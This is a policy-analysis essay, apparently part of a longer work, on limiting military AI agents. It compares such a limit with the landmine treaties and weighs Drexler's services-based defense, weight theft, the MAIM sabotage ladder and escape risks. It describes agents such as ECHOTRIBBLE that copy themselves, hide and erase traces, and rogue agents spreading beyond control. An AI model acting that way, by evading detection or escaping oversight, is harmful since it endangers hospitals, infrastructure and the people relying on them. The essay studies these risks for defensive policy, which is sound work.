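Russia never joined the Mine Ban Treaty, yet Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland stayed in it for more than a decade, and some of them for two. They left after Russia invaded Ukraine and mined large parts of it. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and criticized the withdrawals. Its border is short and remote, but its choice shows that governments in similar positions can disagree about how much landmines matter.

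These members left because of a holdout's aggression, not its refusal to join. Aggression would probably also drive states out of a limit on general agents, and less of it would be enough. Governments left the mine ban to regain a weapon that their own commanders had called unnecessary, so they would leave sooner for one their commanders wanted. Poland has to build mines before it can lay them, but a state with a trained model could have general agents running within days of leaving. If one neighbor's departure were enough to frighten the next, a restriction could collapse before anyone had time to negotiate.

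### Five differences between mines and agents

| Feature | Landmines | Cluster munitions | General agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Modest | Higher, especially when ordinary shells run short | Possibly very high in cyber operations, unproven elsewhere |
| Visibility of use | Mines stay in the ground | Casings and unexploded bombs remain | An agent may hide and erase itself |
| Victims | Thousands a year, most of them civilians | About 1,000 in 2025, most of them civilians | Often indirect and hard to trace |
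| Verification | No inspectors, but physical stocks | The same | Copies that take up no space |
| Can a few outsiders undo the benefit? | Mostly not, unless they invade | Mostly not, unless they invade | Yes, if they run most of the agents |

The landmine ban was possible partly because many armies had concluded that they could defend themselves without mines. Armies have not concluded that they can do without AI agents that can work inside an enemy's network. If agents turned out to be unreliable in war, though, a restriction on them would be much more like the landmine ban.

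Physical evidence lets campaigners hold governments to account. Human Rights Watch investigated rockets that scattered mines around the Ukrainian city of Izium in 2022, while Russian troops held it. Markings on the casings showed that a Soviet factory had made the rockets in 1986. Handwriting on one casing included a Ukrainian word and the name of an organization based in Kyiv, and a photograph of that casing had appeared online with the watermark of a Kyiv charity. Ukraine opened an investigation. An agent such as ECHOTRIBBLE would be designed to leave no comparable physical evidence.

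Even physical evidence does not always settle a dispute. When Thai soldiers stepped on mines in July 2025, Thailand showed diplomats the evidence and formally asked Cambodia for an explanation. A British expert judged that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, but Cambodia insisted that they were old. A dispute over software would be harder to resolve, since an attacker can copy someone else's code.

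Agents would also produce few of the witnesses who made mines shameful. If an agent shut down a hospital's power, the patients' deaths would have no obvious connection to software in another country. Campaigners could still use Price's method and tie agents to an existing rule. For example, an agent that spreads through a water utility on its way to a military target raises the old question of whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians. This method would probably work best after a visible accident.

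Both bans have weak verification. Their members report on themselves, and only about half of the cluster-munition treaty's members regularly submit their annual updates. This is tolerable because a member gains little by cheating. If it secretly kept 10,000 mines and laid one per meter, it would cover 10 kilometers of front, while Poland's borders with Russia and Belarus run for more than 600. A government that hid one copy of a general agent would keep the whole capability, so a restriction on agents needs far better verification than either ban has.

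The last feature matters most because a mine mainly endangers people near it. A country that clears its own land makes its own people safer whatever other countries do. India's mines, for example, do not endanger farmers in Croatia. Each government therefore had a reason to join even if others did not, and the treaty could start with willing states and grow. Ukraine is the exception, because an invader mined its territory. As much as a quarter of the country may now contain mines or unexploded bombs, according to Global Rift.

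Escaped agents can do damage in any country, so each country's safety depends on other countries' agents as well as its own. If the world ran 100 military agents, each with a 0.4% chance per year of escaping and doing worldwide damage, the chance of at least one such escape would be about 33% a year. If the states running ten of them gave them up while the United States and China kept the other 90, the chance would fall only to about 30%. Those states would lose their agents and still bear nearly the same risk.

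States that joined a ban on military AI agents would still gain something at home. A defense ministry that runs no agents cannot have one stolen, and no agent can break into the country's hospitals during its tests. These gains might persuade states that would never have built powerful agents anyway, but not states that fear a rival's agents, and those states' decisions to stay in or leave matter much more.

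Some of the landmine campaigners' methods would still help, such as quickly writing a strict treaty among willing states. But the Ottawa process's strategy of starting without the major powers and waiting for the norm to spread suits a weapon that mostly harms people where it is laid. For general agents, the major powers have to join first.

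## How a services-based defense fares against rogue actors and against great-power holdouts

States that agree to restrict AI agents still have to protect themselves from the agents of any major power that does not join them, and a services-based defense is one way to do that. Drexler argued in 2019 that a well-prepared world could live alongside superintelligent agents that do not share human values, because its defenses would be stronger than the agents. He did not consider what happens when a great power owns the agents and protects them.

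### Drexler's case for a stable world

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes machines with "superpowers" in fields such as hacking, strategy and inventing technology, meaning abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined. Drexler points out that a machine could hack far better than any living person and still have no superpower, if thousands of equally good programs guarded its target networks. It could take over the world only if it were a long way ahead of everyone else.

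His argument has four premises:

1. AI services can reach a superintelligent level before superintelligent general agents exist.
2. People can use those services to strengthen defense.
3. Defenders who prepare without opposition can become very strong.
4. Strong defenses can hold back an agent whatever its goals are.

Because of the last premise, the plan does not depend on anyone learning to give machines good goals. Drexler wanted to simulate contests between attacking and defending services, giving the attackers the advantage in technology and the defenders as much equipment as they needed to win anyway. He thought crude defenses might require harsh limits on what people can own, while better defenses could allow milder limits.

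The first premise is less secure than it was in 2019. Armies already use agents in cyber operations, and no government has announced preparations on the scale he describes. Today's agents are far weaker than the ones he had in mind, so there may still be time to prepare.

The third premise fails for a holdout state. Drexler set aside what he called "thorny, path-dependent questions" about what people want and how they see one another, and imagined security services so impartial that nobody would need to fear them. A government that has refused to limit its AI agents is unlikely to let other countries monitor its laboratories. It may also see their defenses as preparation for an attack, as the security dilemma predicts, and use its own AI services to look for ways around them.

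### A thousandth of the computing power, or two fifths

Suppose the states that accept the restriction have 1,000 units of computing power between them, a rogue actor has 1, and a holdout state has 400. Let *d* be the number of units the defenders must use to cancel one unit of attack. The defense holds against the rogue actor as long as *d* is below 1,000, but against the holdout state only if *d* is below 2.5.

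An attacker can choose where to strike, which raises *d*. If the defenders divide their computing power evenly among 200 systems, each system gets 5 units. A rogue that attacks one system with all its computing power still faces five times as much, but a state that does the same has 80 times as much as the defenders have there. Shared software lowers *d*, because one fix protects every copy of a program.

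The 40% figure may also understate the state's strength, because most of the defenders' computers do civilian work. If the defenders used 10% of their computing power for defense in a crisis while the state used half of its computing power to attack, the state would have 200 units against their 100. The defense would then hold only if defending took less than half as much computing power as attacking. If the United States were the holdout, the defenders might have less computing power than it does.

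A rogue actor has no territory, so it must rent or steal its computers, and it needs money and electricity from companies that answer to some government. A cloud provider can close its account, a bank can freeze its funds, and the police can seize a server or arrest an accomplice, all without risking nuclear retaliation.

These advantages last only if the defenders act early. A rogue agent that doubled its computing power every two weeks by breaking into more machines would match the state in the example after about 17 weeks. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do on its own about an agent that had already spread around the world, and found three options, all of them poor:

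- **Nuclear explosions in space** would send out electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 of them, ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for a first strike.
- **Shutting down the internet** would cripple services that people depend on and probably would not work completely, because the network has so many alternative routes.
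- **A hunter AI** that tracks down the rogue is still speculative, and people could lose control of it too. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), it would probably have to be as unconstrained as the agent it was hunting.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far, and they wanted stronger infrastructure and a detailed plan ready beforehand. This supports Drexler's emphasis on preparation, but it also means that the defense he proposes does not yet exist even against rogue actors, the easier opponent.

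### The defender's tools against a state

| Tool | Against a rogue actor | Against a holdout state |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Good, if companies and police share what they see | Finds large data centers but not what they run |
| Takedown | Police can seize servers and arrest people | Possible only on the defenders' own networks, short of an attack on the state |
| Cutting off chips | Good | Slows a state that buys its chips, but not one that makes them |
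| Sanctions | Banks can freeze its money | Slow, and costly to both sides |
| Hardening | Good for software | Equally good for software, but spies and missiles can get around it |
| Retaliation | Little to threaten | Strong, if the defenders know who attacked |

Detection depends on access. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that governments could manage a few uncooperative states through pressure or the threat of force, but that enough untracked chips in such states could make tracking infeasible. He also warns that governments may exclude chips in secret military data centers from any count. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country could even enter a confrontation without realizing its rival had already hacked it.

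Chip controls work best on new chips, because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. The controls become less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would need about 1,200 after four years at the slowest rate, and only 28 after two years at the fastest. The controls matter even less for a state that already has a good model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

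A major advantage of hardening, which means making systems difficult to break into, is that it doesn't matter who the intruder is. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a defense that could stop a runaway superintelligence would also stop one that a rogue state controlled. That is broadly right for software. Drexler noted that engineers had already built an operating system, seL4, whose security they could prove mathematically. But a proof does not stop a state from bribing an employee, tampering with hardware before delivery or bombing the building.

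Patches also take time to reach machines. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that power and water companies can leave software unpatched for years because they cannot stop the equipment or because the software's maker no longer exists. An attacker could use such a weakness to burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI often favors attackers, which in the example means a large *d*.

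Retaliation works better against a state than against a rogue actor, because a government wants to keep its economy, its army and its hold on power. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not free any country from the threat of nuclear destruction. A state that planned to destroy all of a rival's missiles at once could not realistically test the plan, while the rival could use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its command systems off networks. If he is right, nuclear weapons protect the holdout from invasion and nuclear-armed defenders from conquest by the holdout.

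According to Rendall and colleagues, some scholars doubt that nuclear deterrence would hold, because AI might learn to find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers. They add that even a mistaken fear of a strike on these weapons could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. Nuclear threats are also hard to believe as a response to smaller attacks, such as an agent closing a port for a week, so defenders would have to rely on hardening and non-nuclear reprisals.

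### How a holdout multiplies rogue actors

A holdout's agents can endanger other countries even if its government never orders an attack, most obviously if someone steals them. Barnett notes that training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few can run it afterward. A thief needs only the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, which take up about one terabyte for the best openly available models. Copying them at one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the laboratory capped its outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about nine days, which would give its guards time to notice. Other countries would have no way to check that the laboratory had set such a cap.

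The thief would still have only 1 unit of computing power, but a military model might have learned how to get into the defenders' networks, so *d* could be much higher than for a model built to write office software. A smaller version of this has already happened. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. North Korean hackers used one the next month in WannaCry, a worm that disrupted British hospitals, and Russian hackers used it in June in NotPetya, which did billions of dollars of damage. Microsoft had released a patch in March, so the victims were mostly organizations that had not installed it. A stolen general agent could be worse, because it could look for new ways in after its victims had closed the old one.

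A holdout could also give agents to a militia or a criminal gang and deny it. The group would have only the modest resources of a rogue actor, but other states' police could not reach it if it worked from the holdout's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues think attacks made with AI may be hard to trace, which would make this arrangement more tempting.

Escape is a greater danger with military agents than with civilian ones. A company's coding agent that escapes probably hasn't been trained to hide. An agent like ECHOTRIBBLE, designed to copy itself and avoid detection, would be very hard to find. If it escaped from inside a rival's network, its owner could not warn anyone without admitting the break-in.

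Finally, other states may drop their limits. If an ally with 300 units did so because it feared the holdout, the defenders would have 700 units, and the two states outside the restriction would have 700 between them. If those two acted together, the defense would hold only if *d* were below 1, rather than below 2.5. Each new military program would also be another place from which a model could be stolen or an agent could escape.

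### When the holdout needs help

A runaway agent would also threaten the government that built it. The US Army's agents practice on the Army's own network, so a runaway one might have more information about that network than about any foreign one. Its owner would have good reason to want it stopped everywhere, including on foreign computers that only other governments can search.

The owner would also have information the defenders need: a copy of the model, a record of the agent's targets and perhaps the secret key that signs a stop order. If the agent's copies doubled every six hours, two days of the owner's silence would leave 256 times as many to find.

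An early warning could also prevent a war. In Smith and colleagues' exercise, participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue agent for the attack. A message saying that the agent had escaped would help them choose, but they would have reason to doubt it, because a government that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing. Handing over the model or the key would be more convincing, since it would help the defenders stop the attack.

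In 1971, while still building up their nuclear arsenals, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. The new US–China channel for AI incidents could serve a similar purpose.

Governments do not always give such warnings, though. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Soviet officials made no public announcement for more than two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. An agent trained to hide might give foreign observers no such evidence. If governments agreed in advance on what each would report, and to whom, silence would be harder to excuse. Vermeer also concludes that governments need to coordinate before a crisis, because drastic action by one country on short notice would be risky and probably insufficient.

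### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Other strategists would try to stop a dangerous program before it produced such an agent. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They fear that one state will use AI to gain a decisive lead, most likely by letting AI systems carry out AI research without people. That state could then dominate its rivals, or lose control of the AI and endanger them, so the rivals would sabotage the project. A state that expected sabotage would not start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes relations between the major powers.

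They picture the threats as a ladder, with each step more dangerous than the one before:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Secretly spoil the training or steal the model.
3. Openly hack the data center or its power supply.
4. Hit the data center or a power plant with missiles.
5. Threaten or attack targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The threat depends on large projects staying vulnerable. The paper argues that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long. It proposes that governments agree not to fortify their data centers, to build them far from cities and to let inspectors confirm which ones run only everyday services.

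Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack. Sabotage may also achieve little, because developers can rebuild a data center or move the training elsewhere. And a saboteur may fear retaliation, since a 2018 American nuclear policy document left open the possibility of answering a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

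Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without using nuclear weapons. He expects each side to watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), worry that if developers learn to keep hackers out, missiles would be the only way left to attack AI sites, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

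By a rough calculation, the case for sabotage depends heavily on the risk of escalation. Suppose sabotage has a 60% chance of working and a 2% chance of starting a major war, and that such a war would be ten times as bad as domination by a rival. A government should then attack only if it is more than 33% sure that the rival's project would otherwise lead to domination. If the risk of war is 5%, it must be more than 83% sure. At 6% it should never attack, and a rival that understood this could ignore the threat.

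Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on one another's AI projects and prepare to attack them regardless, so they should explain in advance what would provoke an attack. They propose fully automated AI research as a red line and say that most forecasts expect it to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They add that the scheme aims to stop a project, not to punish its owner, so a saboteur does not need to reveal itself.

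Their last point answers the attribution objection well. They are also right that a vague threat can deter, as American threats seem to have deterred cyberattacks on the power grid. The credibility objection is harder to meet, because the later steps on the ladder are acts of war against a nuclear power. The early steps are more believable, and even if they only delayed a rival, they could leave time to reach an agreement. *Refining MAIM*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that all of this depends on there being some stage of AI progress that outsiders can recognize and interrupt in time.

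Sabotage would help enforce a restriction on agents only against the few enormous projects it targets. The agents that armies are testing run on much less computing power, and a military that ran modest agents in foreign networks would probably never cross the red line for sabotage. But if the threat of sabotage kept a holdout from getting far ahead, it would also keep the holdout's agents from gaining a superpower in Bostrom's sense, which would make Drexler's defense easier.

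A services-based defense conflicts with MAIM, however, because it would run largely in big data centers. If the defenders left these open to attack, as MAIM recommends, a holdout could disable the defense at the start of a war. Mazarr would rather hide, disperse and harden AI systems and have both countries promise not to attack each other's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack. Both approaches suit a services-based defense much better, but hidden and scattered computers are harder for a rival to inspect, which would make any limit on agents harder to verify.

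### One holdout or several

The outcome also depends on what the holdouts build and how many there are. The values of *d* in this table come from the example and assume each side uses the same share of its computing power.

| Holdouts | Where rogue agents come from | What the defense needs |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, using only narrow weapon autonomy | Criminals, companies and civilian laboratories | Early preparation and *d* below 1,000 |
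| One with general agents | The same, plus theft and escape from its programs | Early preparation and warnings of escapes. Against the state itself, *d* below 2.5 or effective deterrence |
| Several with general agents | The same, from many programs at once | *d* below 1 if the holdouts act together, and a way to tell attackers apart |

Holdouts that use only narrow weapon autonomy leave the defense almost intact. Their drones could kill many people in a war, but a drone cannot copy itself around the world, and stolen drone software would not give a rogue actor a general agent. These states could join the defense, since they have no general agents to hide. The other members' main worry would be that such a state had secretly started using general agents, because a state with a good model could set them up quickly.

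With one general-agent holdout, the defense would probably still contain rogue actors if the defenders had prepared and the holdout reported its accidents, but it would not defeat the holdout. The likely result is a harsher version of today's cyber rivalry, in which nuclear deterrence prevents the worst attacks and hardened systems limit the rest. This assumes that the holdout's capabilities stay roughly the same relative to the defenders'. Drexler noted that if AI speeds up AI research, the leader could gain a wide lead over everyone else. A state that went from 40% of the defenders' computing power to several times as much could overwhelm a defense that had worked the year before.

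Several holdouts with general agents would be much harder to defend against than one. Few powerful states would be left to share the cost of a common defense, and an agent found in a hospital network could have come from any of half a dozen armies. A government that misjudged its origin might retaliate against the wrong country. The defense could work only if defending cost about the same as attacking, or less.

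The prospects for defense vary greatly by field. Software offers the most hope, because defenders can prove that some programs are secure and can copy a fix at almost no cost. Missile defense is close to hopeless at present, so states have to rely on deterrence.

Biology may be the worst case, because a pathogen spreads by itself while researchers spend months or years developing a cure, so even a rogue with 0.1% of the defenders' computing power is dangerous. Fearon, who doubts that AI will upset the nuclear balance, worries more about AI helping small groups make biological and chemical weapons. The best protection is to keep the means away from them, for example by having companies that make DNA to order refuse requests for known pathogens. This works less well if thieves steal a capable model without safeguards from an army's laboratory and use it to find another route.
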